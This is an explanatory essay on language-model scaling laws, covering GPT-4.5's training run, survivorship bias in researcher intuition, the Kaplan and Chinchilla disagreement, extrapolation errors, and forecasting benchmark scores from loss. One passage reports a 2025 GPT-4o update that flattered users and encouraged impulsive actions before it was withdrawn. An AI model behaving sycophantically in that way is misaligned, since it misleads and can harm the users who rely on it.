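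Lockwood, the commentator who called GPT-4.5 a nail in the coffin for scaling laws, quotes a team member who said the GPT models have two defining characteristics: their loss is predictable, and a lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". The team could therefore calculate the loss in advance but had to use the finished model to learn how it had improved. They noticed more common sense, a better grasp of nuance and abilities that nobody had expected. As with GPT-4, outsiders have only the company's word that the loss was predictable.

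The run needed constant attention. The team started it with unsolved problems because waiting for a perfect system would have delayed it unreasonably. The projected time to completion was about two years at first, and it fell as engineers fixed faults. They also made changes during the run, some of which helped more than they expected. As with Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, such changes weaken any forecast made from small runs.

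Much of the daily work was watching loss curves and other noisy readings, which one team member compared to "reading tea leaves". One team member estimated that when something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. They attributed this to paranoia and thought the rate was about right, because a team with fewer false alarms wouldn't be looking closely enough.

One of the warnings, an occasional crash perhaps once in every hundred or thousand steps, came from a real fault. The team investigated it even though it was rare enough to dismiss. Engineers listed the possible causes and voted on them, and the true cause got the fewest votes. It was an error in a routine that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the widely used software library on which OpenAI had built its training program. The error affected only a rarely used path through the code, which OpenAI's program happened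 to take. Fixing it solved several problems that had seemed unrelated. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the fault had also caused silent errors, in which the program carries on with wrong results and gives no warning.

This story only partly supports expert intuition. Experienced engineers were right to insist on an explanation for a fault they could easily have ignored. But they ranked the correct explanation last among the possibilities, and someone found it by reading through the code.

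### Deciding what GPT-4.5 was worth

Hours before GPT-4.5's release, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model proved that scaling could continue and lay at the "next order of magnitude". Altman was more guarded. He warned that it was not a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers) and that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) called it the company's best model yet for chat and emphasised its "EQ", or emotional intelligence.

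Many people were disappointed by GPT-4.5. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet* said the model looked "underwhelming" and asked why it scored worse on benchmarks than models released months earlier. OpenAI's technical paper at first stated that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, but the company deleted that line within hours, according to Fortune.

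The team remembered the reception differently, saying in the April conversation that people had liked the model much more than the team had expected. This deserves some scepticism, because they were talking about their own work at about the time OpenAI announced the model's withdrawal. It could still be true of the users who cared most about conversation and style.

GPT-4.5's poor benchmark scores are easier to understand when compared with those of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that did better. TBPN Digest's summary of a broadcast put GPT-4.5's scores roughly where a scaling curve would have. The speakers guessed from o3's output speed that it was smaller than GPT-4, and attributed its strength to reinforcement learning. A model can match the pretraining curve exactly and still score lower than a smaller model that has had a different kind of training.

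Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates what this difference was worth. OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With newer post-training techniques, the same $2 million could produce the same overall performance from a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain. Nobody could have predicted this from a curve of pretraining loss, because the saving came from post-training. This is a strong argument for judgement, since somebody has to decide which kind of training to spend the money on. But judgement didn't spare OpenAI the expensive option in this case, because the company had probably committed to it before the cheaper one existed.

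People also disagreed about what should follow, though their positions were compatible with the same loss curve. Altman had already announced that GPT-4.5 would be the last OpenAI model built with the same pretraining method. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* predicted that growth in pretraining would eventually resume, because a larger, smarter model needs fewer reasoning tokens to reach an answer and could become cheaper to use.

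### Decisions that remain after the curve is fitted

A developer has to decide which results from small training runs to believe, and a poor choice of text for measuring the loss can mislead it. The GPT-4.5 team explained that if the held-out text is too similar to the training data, a change that helps the model memorise will seem to make it smarter. OpenAI's internal code served the team best because they knew none of it was public. It took judgement to recognise the problem and think of a test that avoided it.

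Developers must also decide how many changes to combine at once. Adding them one by one is slow, but a developer who adds ten together and gets a disappointing result won't know which to remove. Even after its scaling studies, the GPT-4.5 team was surprised by how different parts of its work scaled. Experience probably helps most in guessing which changes will interfere with one another, since a developer can then test those together and skip the other combinations.

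Whether to stop or restart a run depends on how much computing time is lost by pausing for a false alarm and by ignoring a real fault. Suppose a pause to investigate wastes one day of computing and ignoring a real fault wastes fourteen. A pause is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is more than one in fourteen, or about 7%. On these invented figures, a team whose alarms are real half the time should investigate all of them, and many fainter signs too. Somebody still has to estimate the numbers, and people who look at the same curve can differ widely, as the outside observers of that Marin run did.

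The last decision is whether the model is good enough to release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI, 2025). The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Next-token loss doesn't measure flattery, so a developer has to know to test for it or notice it in use. Tay thinks researchers should read their models' outputs themselves, and serious developers should write their own tests and keep them private, because published tests end up in training data.

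### Why stories of good intuition mislead

Most of the evidence for this skill consists of stories about runs that worked. Wei writes that he has several times seen yolo runs succeed on the first or second try, but he doesn't say how many he saw fail. The table of invented odds shows why the failures matter. A researcher who gets each of ten choices right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of success on one run and about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once in two. If twenty such researchers each make two attempts, about four will succeed. Their colleagues will remember those four as unusually gifted, although all twenty are equally skilled.

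Judging researchers' intuition by its well-known successes is an example of *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a method only by the cases that lasted long enough to be noticed. AI research is especially prone to it. Wei says a researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still be successful by producing one important work every few years, because a career is judged by its best five works. Counting only the best work is a poor way to find out how often researchers' guesses are right, though it may be a sensible way to reward them. Developers document some failed runs, but they have much less reason to publicise them than successful ones. Wei also admits that ego plays a part. A researcher who believes in an idea may look for evidence that supports it and make excuses when an experiment goes against it.

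Reka is an example of the same problem. Tay's interviewer remarked that a lot of people do all this work and end up with middling results, and podcasts seldom invite those people to explain their intuition. Tay acknowledges the role of luck, writing that Reka's yolo runs "fortunately turned out well". He also recalls that UL2, a good model with 20 billion parameters that he built at Google, came from a job he had accidentally left running for a month.

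Tay's intuition was partly a summary of measurements made at Google. He and several colleagues there had compared many modifications to the transformer and found that most made no difference, but SwiGLU did. He had also tested two ways of representing word order for PaLM, the predecessor of PaLM 2. Reka could manage with few experiments because Google had already run many, so its experience is only weak evidence that intuition can replace measurement. It is fairly good evidence that measurements made at one company remain useful at another, although Tay notes that they don't transfer perfectly, since differences in hardware and data can change the outcome.

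### The practitioners' reply

People who rely on judgement can accept much of this. Wei says that intuition comes from years of experiments, so tracing it back to old results doesn't refute him. An experienced researcher can also draw on hundreds of runs with different architectures, data and bugs, many of which would be useless for fitting a scaling law because a fit usually needs runs from one family of models. Relying on judgement doesn't require rejecting formulas, either. Tay says "you cannot cheat the scaling laws" in the same interview in which he defends yolo runs.

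They can also object that the comparison with a careful ladder is unfair. Reka couldn't have afforded one. Its real alternatives were to test a few things properly and leave everything else at its default, or to copy another developer's published recipe, so an experienced guess only had to do better than those.

Repeated success would better answer the charge of survivorship bias. With an 11% chance each time, a particular researcher has only about a 1% chance of succeeding twice, so luck would be a poor explanation for a few people with long records of success. Wei seems to have such people in mind, but he doesn't name them or give their records. Reka's three models don't settle the question, because one team made them within a few months and they probably shared much of their recipe.

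Tay's claim that a good team improves quickly is harder to test than a forecast, because it can still be right if the first attempt fails, as long as later ones succeed. A fair test would require researchers to pre-register their guesses and count how many were correct, and there are a few measured comparisons of this kind. Wei came close to running one on himself when he spent a month ablating each decision he had made by intuition while working on deep research, OpenAI's tool for long investigations on the web. He writes that he learned a lot about which kinds of reinforcement learning work, but he doesn't say how many of his original guesses were right.

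## How far a fitted curve can be trusted beyond its data

Researchers fit a scaling law to small runs, and curves that are almost identical over those runs can give quite different forecasts for a run hundreds of times larger. Anyone can see how closely the curve follows the small runs, which can make it seem safer than an expert's hunch, but a close fit there doesn't show that the forecast is accurate.

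In the invented example from the first section, the forecaster assumed an irreducible loss of 1.7. Suppose a second forecaster assumes 1.5 instead. Both forecasters' curves pass exactly through the two measured losses, at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss if the irreducible loss is 1.7 | Loss if it is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.300 | 2.300 |
| 10^21 | 2.180 | 2.180 |
| 10^23 | 2.007 | 1.991 |
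| 10^26 | 1.857 | 1.802 |

The two forecasts of loss differ by about 0.02 at 10^23 FLOP and by about 0.055 at 10^26 FLOP. The curve is so flat by 10^26 FLOP that, if the first forecaster is right, reaching the loss the second expects there would take about 90 times as much compute. At 10^23 FLOP, the gap is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of less than two.

Most of this trouble comes from the irreducible loss, or floor. Far beyond the data, the other terms of the formula shrink towards zero, so the forecast becomes little more than an estimate of the floor. Small runs are a poor guide to the floor because their losses are still well above it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Small-Scale Experiments* that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to level off. Zhao and Ren (2026) illustrate the problem with synthetic runs in *Foundations of the Scaling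 Law*. The margin of error widens with distance even when the forecaster knows the floor, and estimating it adds more uncertainty.

### How two good fits led to opposite advice

The most expensive known example concerns how large a model to train. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on bigger models. A developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only about 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both by about 3.2 times. If a developer's compute grows a thousandfold, the 2020 rule leads to a model about five times larger than the 2022 rule does.

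Developers followed the earlier advice for two years, so the early large models had too little training text for their size. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind recommended about 20. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about as much compute. Chinchilla was also much cheaper to run, and the formula is now known by its name.

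Hoffmann's formula can be used to estimate how much compute the mistake wasted. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 40% of the compute, using the original paper's constants, or about 60%, using those from a later replication. Both figures are approximate because GPT-3 trained on different text, but by either one, a large part of its compute was wasted.

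Kaplan's curve fitted its own runs well, so the problem could not be seen from the fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* summarises two investigations from 2024 into what went wrong. Pearce and Song attributed much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team had left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers the network can process.

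Leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count makes small models look much smaller than they are but barely affects large ones, which changes the slope of the fitted curve. In the smallest model in Hoffmann's study, the table has about 16 million of the 44 million parameters. In the largest, it has about 165 million of 16 billion, or 1%. When Pearce and Song put the embeddings back, the exponent for model size rose from 0.135 to 0.366.

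Porian and colleagues found three causes. Kaplan's team had not counted the compute used by the network's last layer. It had also used an unsuitable *warm-up*, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs to its full value, and had not tuned the optimizer separately for each size of model. Hoffmann's team had instead put much of the blame on how the learning rate changed during training. Later summaries of Porian's work disagree about how much that mattered.

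### One set of runs, two sets of constants

Hoffmann's team estimated the best model size in three ways, and the third, which used the five-constant formula, disagreed with the other two. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they recovered from the original paper. The third method agreed with the others once they fixed problems in the curve-fitting program and left the constants unrounded.

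| | Original constants | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Model-size term | 406.4 / N^0.34 | 482.0 / N^0.348 |
| Text term | 410.7 / D^0.28 | 2,085.4 / D^0.366 |
| Forecast for 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Forecast for 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.80 | 1.88 |

For a model of Chinchilla's size, the two versions' forecasts differ by less than 0.04, although their constants are far apart. The original's floor is 0.13 lower, but its penalty for limited text is 0.09 higher, so the differences largely cancel. At 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 200 times as much compute, both text penalties are smaller and offset less of the difference between the floors, so the gap between the forecasts doubles to about 0.08. The original constants give a loss of 1.80, which is below the replication's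 floor, so according to the replication no model could reach it on this text with any amount of compute.

The advice about model size has held up much better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* reports that the parameter counts in the original paper differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same architectures. Refitting the law with each version of the counts still gave a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

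They then falsified the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the recommended ratio, but it stayed constant as compute grew. Random errors mostly made the estimates less certain. The damaging changes affected small and large models differently. For example, adding a fixed number of parameters to every model made the best ratio rise with compute, and subtracting a fixed number made it fall. Something similar happened when Kaplan's team left out the embeddings. The study concludes that Chinchilla's main advice withstands sizable errors and that practitioners can keep relying on it.

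This supports using the curve to choose a model size more than using it to forecast loss. The added or subtracted parameters moved the estimated floor anywhere from about 1.57 to 1.90, a range wide enough to make a long extrapolation unreliable. Developers can also get the size somewhat wrong without much harm. By the replication's constants, a model half or twice the size of Chinchilla, trained with the same compute, would have a loss only about 0.005 higher.

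### Why small models need the most tuning

Lourie and colleagues think poor tuning is the usual reason scaling laws appear to fail for very small models, though many researchers have concluded that the laws don't work at that size. The team fitted a law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. If the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, the largest test used about 60 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

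At each size they tried many random *configurations*, or combinations of hyperparameter values, and kept the best. With 4 configurations per size, they saw no scaling law. With 16, the points were still too scattered for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was clear, but its forecasts were poor until they tried 256. Many researchers would have stopped long before 256 and concluded that there was no law.

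Small models need this much searching because good configurations are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At these rates, four random tries have about a 28% chance of including at least one such configuration at the smaller size and about a 73% chance at the larger. Even coming within 0.1 bits per character is a loose standard, because if a token averages four characters, that gap is about 0.28 on the per-token scale, more than twice the improvement from a tenfold increase in compute in the invented example.

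The number of hyperparameters that matter also falls as models grow. Some hardly affect the result near the best configuration, and others have overlapping effects. Lourie and colleagues estimated an effective number, γ, and found that it dropped to about one in their larger models. The expected error from incomplete tuning shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of configurations tried. Trying four times as many configurations cuts the error by a factor of 16 if γ is 1, but only by half if γ is 4.

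Poor tuning of the small models can bias the fitted curve as well as add noise. If the small models are further from their best loss than the large ones, the curve will look too steep, and the forecast for the next size will tend to be too optimistic. Running the same number of experiments at every size makes this worse. Developers most need tuning searches at small sizes, where each run also takes the least compute. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million, each of which takes under an hour on a single chip.

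Other improvements made the law more precise but weren't needed to detect it. Tuning separately for every combination of model size and text halved the squared error on the largest models, and lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut it by 98%. By contrast, six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. This is compatible with Pearce and Song, who asked a different question, because curves can fit the losses under several ways of counting and still imply different ways to divide compute between model and text.

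### What Lourie and colleagues do instead of extrapolating

Even with good tuning, the floor remained hard to estimate. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent samples of 128 runs, with models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near the data but spread apart beyond it, because each sample gave a very different floor. Comparing two designs by extending their curves far enough therefore amounts to comparing two poor estimates of the floor. The researchers recommend asking several questions about how a design behaves as it grows, and using the fitted curve to answer only one of them, rather than simply choosing the design with the lowest forecast loss.

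They tried this on an old question about where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a manageable range. The original design put them after each block of computation (post-norm), and later designs moved them in front (pre-norm). Lourie says the field took nearly three years and needed a theoretical paper to settle on pre-norm. They tried to answer the question with models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using as much compute in total as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

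The first check showed that the search had found the best settings for both designs, though post-norm needed more searching. The second tested whether tuning became easier with size, since a design that stays hard to tune may go wrong when a developer scales it up. Pre-norm became much easier to tune, while many post-norm runs still settled at a worse loss. The third check confirmed that models with equal loss did about equally well on a few simple tasks, whichever design they used.

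The researchers compared the scaling laws only after that. Pre-norm was better within the range of sizes they had tested. Beyond that range, the prediction depended on whether they assumed that the two designs shared a floor. With a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead, but with separate floors the curves eventually crossed and post-norm became better. The measurements couldn't show which assumption was right, so the researchers relied on the rest of the evidence and recommended pre-norm. They argued that a design that is better in theory is still worse in practice if nobody can find good settings for it.

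This is a sensible way to make the decision, and it shows where judgement enters a careful quantitative study. It is a weaker test of the method because everyone involved already knew that pre-norm had won. A team that didn't know might have given more weight to the curves that crossed. The approach also compares only model designs trained on the same text, and Lourie and colleagues say that small experiments are much less useful for deciding which text to train on.

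### Pilot runs that are too similar

Even a well-tuned set of runs can leave the formula's constants uncertain if the runs are too similar. Suppose a developer follows Chinchilla's ratio and trains every small model on exactly 20 tokens per parameter. Each doubling of model size then also doubles the amount of training text. The loss falls, but the developer can't tell how much of the improvement came from the larger model and how much from the extra text.

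The algebra shows why. If D = 20N, and the exponents a and b happen to be equal, then Hoffmann's formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/20^a)/N^a

The runs determine the whole bracket but not A and B separately. A large A with a small B fits just as well as a small A with a large B. In practice the exponents differ a little, so a fitting program will still return values for A and B, but small errors in the measured losses can change them enormously. The forecast may be accurate for another model trained on 20 tokens per parameter but quite wrong for one trained on 200.

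Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, tested how the choice of training runs affects a fitted curve's forecasts, using about 1,900 small models with 5 million to 77 million parameters. One set of runs used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text, so the ratio varied much more. Curves fitted to the fixed-ratio runs explained more of the variation in loss within the fitted data (98.5% against 95.3%) but less on runs left out of the fit (83.7% against 93.2%). The wider grid gave better forecasts in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons.

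The two designs could also lead to opposite advice. On Wikipedia text, the runs with fixed ratios implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, while the wider grid gave C^0.68. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the best model would be 12 times larger under the first fit and about 110 times larger under the second. This gap is wider than the one between Kaplan and Hoffmann, even though both fits used the same training recipe. The second result isn't trustworthy either, because that fit put the irreducible loss at zero, which can't be right for real text.

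It is less clear how much this matters for bigger models. When Kricheli and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten public collections of runs, the more varied designs did better only about half the time. The mathematical problem remains at larger sizes, but published designs seldom use a single fixed ratio, and other errors may matter more. The remedy also requires few extra resources. Kricheli and colleagues suggest, for example, splitting 20 runs evenly between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. Ladders like Delphi's already vary the ratio because they train several model sizes at each compute budget.

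### How large the errors are in practice

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 published models, so its results are less likely to reflect one lucky or unlucky set of models. Its best predictions were typically off by about 4% of the loss. Part of this error is unavoidable, since retraining the same model from different random starting weights can change the loss by up to 3.5%. The study also found no widely adopted design change that had been justified by an improvement of less than 4%.

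The *Guide*'s error of 4% is very large compared with the 0.2% that Marin achieved with Delphi, but Marin designed its runs for the purpose, while the *Guide* had to use whatever other developers had published. The 4% figure is probably a better estimate for someone fitting a curve to models that others have trained, and too pessimistic for a developer with a careful ladder of runs. The simplest alternative, assuming that the large model would only match the best small one, gave a much larger average error of 18%.

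Adding more small models to the fit often improved forecasts as much as adding larger ones, because a single unusual run can distort the fit. The researchers suggest using at least five models, preferably of different sizes. In the Pythia family, adding a larger model with an unusual loss made the forecast worse, and the standard statistical check of leaving out each model in turn didn't identify that model as the cause. Forecasts could still be reliable for a Pythia model 34 times larger than those in the fit.

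The same study recommends using losses from partway through each run as well as the final ones, which gives the forecaster many more points without more training. This advice is in tension with Lourie's finding that lowering the learning rate at the end of each run removed nearly all the remaining error, since midway losses are recorded before that step. Someone who has only a few published models may have to accept the extra points, but a developer building a new ladder can use only the final losses.

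*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* tests how far the standard formula can extrapolate. The formula described Hoffmann's data well, including the largest runs, when it was fitted to the whole dataset. But when fitted only to the lower-compute runs, it was noticeably worse at predicting runs with up to 50 times as much compute. In effect, the good fit had depended on including the runs that a forecaster would want to predict.

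They propose a replacement that imitates training more directly. It treats the model as a point moving down into a valley with many dimensions, some steep and some nearly flat. Each update moves the point downhill but also adds some random movement, which larger batches of text reduce. A larger model can move in more of the dimensions. From these assumptions they calculate the expected loss after any number of updates, so their formula can account for batch size, which Hoffmann's omits.

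They compared the two on their own models, which had up to 2 billion parameters, with a gap in compute of up to about 1,000 times.

| Formula | Error on the runs in the fit | Error on the larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| Noisy quadratic system | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The units are arbitrary. Chinchilla fitted the small runs more than three times as closely as the new formula did, but its forecasts of the large runs were more than three times as bad. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the new formula's up to an extrapolation factor of about 20, and much worse by 100.

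Delphi's factor was about 333, so 20 is not a general limit. The experiments with the new formula also started all the main runs at the same learning rate. If Lourie and colleagues are right, that would have hurt some sizes more than others, and part of Chinchilla's poor performance may come from the runs rather than the formula. So far the new formula has been tried only on fairly small models, and its forecasts are too sensitive to changes in the learning rate.

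### Honest margins of error

A forecaster who can't remove these errors can at least report them. The usual method calculates a range from how far the small runs scatter around the fitted curve. This calculation assumes that the formula is correct and that the large run will scatter in the same way, so the range leaves out the main dangers of extrapolation.

In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi measured the effect on simulated data modelled on the Pythia family. For models beyond the fitted sizes, ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so only 61% of the time. The 61% is joint coverage, which normally requires every outcome in a set to fall inside its predicted range, a stricter test than getting one forecast right. Even so, a developer who took the 95% at face value would be badly overconfident.

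Their alternative sets the range using *conformal prediction*. The forecaster fits the curve to some of the runs, measures its percentage errors on others, and makes the range wide enough to have covered the target share of those other runs. With a target of 90%, the ranges contained 89.7% of the outcomes, though they were wider than the usual ranges.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation, and the method is harder to apply to real ladders. Its usual guarantee assumes that the runs used to measure the errors are comparable to the run being forecast, which may not hold when that run is several hundred times larger. A 90% range also requires at least nine runs that were not used in the fit, while the official law for Marin's Hero Run came from a ladder of four. With so few runs, a forecaster has to judge how wide the range should be.

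### What the forecaster still has to choose

Researchers haven't agreed on a formula. Most use Hoffmann's, which has five constants, but they disagree about whether that is too many or too few. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* found that the constants rise and fall together across families of models, so three numbers capture almost all the variation. The noisy quadratic system, which has up to eight constants, forecast better than Hoffmann's formula. A simpler formula is easier to fit to a few runs, but it may be wrong in a way that shows only at large scale.

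The floor is harder to choose because the small runs contain little information about it. The forecaster can estimate it along with the other constants, but another sample of runs might give a very different answer. The forecaster can also fix it in advance, as Marin did at 1.5 for the Hero Run. Fixing it makes repeated fits agree, but they may all be wrong by the same amount. A sensible precaution is to calculate the forecast with several plausible floors and see whether the decision changes.

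Forecasters also have to decide which points to leave out. The *Guide* recommends dropping the earliest part of each run, when the loss is erratic. For the Pythia and OPT families, ignoring the first 10 billion tokens reduced errors from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. Dropping a whole model is riskier, because its loss may be high due to a bug or because the design gets worse at that size, and these look the same on the graph. A forecaster who decides after seeing how each choice affects the forecast can easily end up with the one they hoped for.

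The remaining choice is how far to extrapolate. The survey by Li and colleagues found no consensus on this, and only 13 of its 51 papers trained any model above 2 billion parameters, so most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than those developers care about. A shorter extrapolation requires a larger and more expensive pilot run. If the final run costs $200 million, a pilot with one-twentieth of the compute would cost about $10 million, and one at Delphi's factor of 333 would cost about $600,000. The cheaper pilot may be enough to show later that the large run has gone badly wrong. The more expensive pilot could be worth the money if the developer is choosing between two recipes whose forecasts differ by 1%.

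## Whether benchmark scores can be calculated from the loss

A developer can predict the loss of two planned models to within a fraction of a per cent and still not know which will write better code. Customers pay for working programs and correct answers, which benchmark scores measure more directly than loss does. Researchers have forecast some of these scores well from small runs, but have had much less success with other benchmarks that look similar.

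### From loss to score in two steps

Forecasters usually fit a scaling law to a ladder of smaller runs and use it to forecast the large run's loss. They then convert that loss into a benchmark score using a second curve, fitted to the losses and scores of existing models.

The second curve is normally S-shaped. A weak model can only guess, so on a test with four options per question it scores about 25% however high its loss is. A very strong model gets nearly everything right, so lowering its loss further raises its score only slightly. Most of the rise happens in between, often over a narrow range of losses.

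Take an invented benchmark with four options, on which

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(20(L − 2.0)))

The 0.25 is the score from guessing, and the 0.75 is the difference between that and a perfect score. At a loss of 2.0, the model's score is halfway between the two. The 20 sets how steeply the curve rises at that point. The table applies this formula to the invented scaling curve from the first section, extended to larger runs.

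| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.30 | 25% |
| 10^21 | 2.18 | 27% |
| 10^22 | 2.08 | 38% |
| 10^23 | 2.01 | 59% |
| 10^24 | 1.95 | 80% |
| 10^25 | 1.90 | 91% |

The loss falls smoothly, but the score barely moves at first and then climbs by 21 points twice in a row. In the steep part, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score. A model with a loss of 2.00 scores about 62%, and one with a loss of 2.02 scores about 55%. A forecast of the loss that is off by 1% is decent, but here that error changes the score by about seven points. Near the bottom of the curve, at a loss of 2.18, the same error would change the score by less than one point.

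The previous section's two forecasters, who disagreed only about the irreducible loss, would predict scores of about 60% and 66% at 10^23 FLOP. They would also have had to get the S-curve from another source, because they could infer almost nothing from their two small runs about where it starts to rise or how steep it is. Those runs score 25% and 27%, and on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by a point or two.

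Forecasters can get around this in two ways. They can include existing larger models, which have reached the steep part of the curve, or they can replace the general loss with *task loss*, the model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. Task loss can improve while the score stays at 25%, because a model that still picks the wrong option may give the right one more probability than a smaller model did.

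### Forecasts that came close

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding performance directly from compute, without using the loss. It used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. A model's *pass rate* on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded its forecasts before training finished. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

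On a logarithmic scale, a rise in the pass rate from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so the measure improves even while a model fails nearly every time. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore left out problems the small models could not solve at all, which are the ones a forecaster would most like to know about.

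OpenAI also gave an example of a task on which performance is hard to predict, called Hindsight Neglect. The model reads about a bet and has to say whether it was worth taking, given the odds. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the prompt first gives several solved examples in which every good bet happened to win and every bad one to lose. The final question breaks this pattern, for example with a good bet that lost. A model that has learned the wrong lesson from the examples judges the bet by its outcome. Earlier models had become worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

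Meta used the two-step method for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the small runs used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, so the final run used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of them. Meta fitted a straight line to forecast task loss from compute, then an S-curve to convert task loss into accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the forecast slightly underestimated the model's final accuracy.

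That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but it is only one benchmark, and an easy one for a model of this size. After post-training, the model scored 96.9% on it, near the top of the S-curve, where even a fairly large error in the predicted loss barely changes the predicted score. Meta also fitted the S-curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute, so the second step extrapolated much less far than the first.

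*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports prediction errors on eight benchmarks for two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The predictions came from a ladder of 16 runs, with models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Together, these runs used less than 1% of the compute of the two large models. By the usual approximation, the extrapolation factor was about 80 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 200 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

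For each benchmark, they fitted Hoffmann's formula to the task loss. They then fitted an S-curve to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy, recorded during and at the end of the small runs. The forecasts for both models were within 2 points on four benchmarks, including MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The average error over all eight benchmarks was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger.

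The worst forecasts were for ARC Challenge and its easier companion, ARC-Easy. The first step overestimated the larger model's task loss by 9% on one and 16% on the other, so the second step predicted scores that were too low. Meta had succeeded on ARC Challenge with the same general method, but here it did poorly on the same questions with weaker target models. The forecasts also weren't blind, because Bhagia and colleagues tried several versions of the method on the same two models before recommending one. A developer using it on a new run will probably see slightly larger errors.

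Marin forecast Delphi's results on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) in a similar way. The team used the ladder to forecast smooth measures, such as the probability the model gives to each option, and converted these into scores with an S-curve fitted to other developers' models. Delphi's own ladder could not have supplied the curve, because it stopped at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and scores stay near chance below about 10^21 even while the probabilities improve. Marin's notes on the model give the 0.2% error for the loss but no error for the benchmarks, so they are better evidence of how to make such a forecast than of its accuracy.

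### Predicting the score without the loss

Each step in the two-step method adds some error, and the second can magnify the error from the first. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that it is better to fit the score directly to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, adjusted for guessing so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The forecaster estimates the constants A and α separately for each benchmark. Suppose Q is 40% in one run and 55% in another with ten times the compute. The negative logarithm of Q falls from 0.92 to 0.60, which means it is multiplied by 0.65. Multiplying by 0.65 again for each further tenfold increase in compute gives forecasts for Q of 68% and then 78%.

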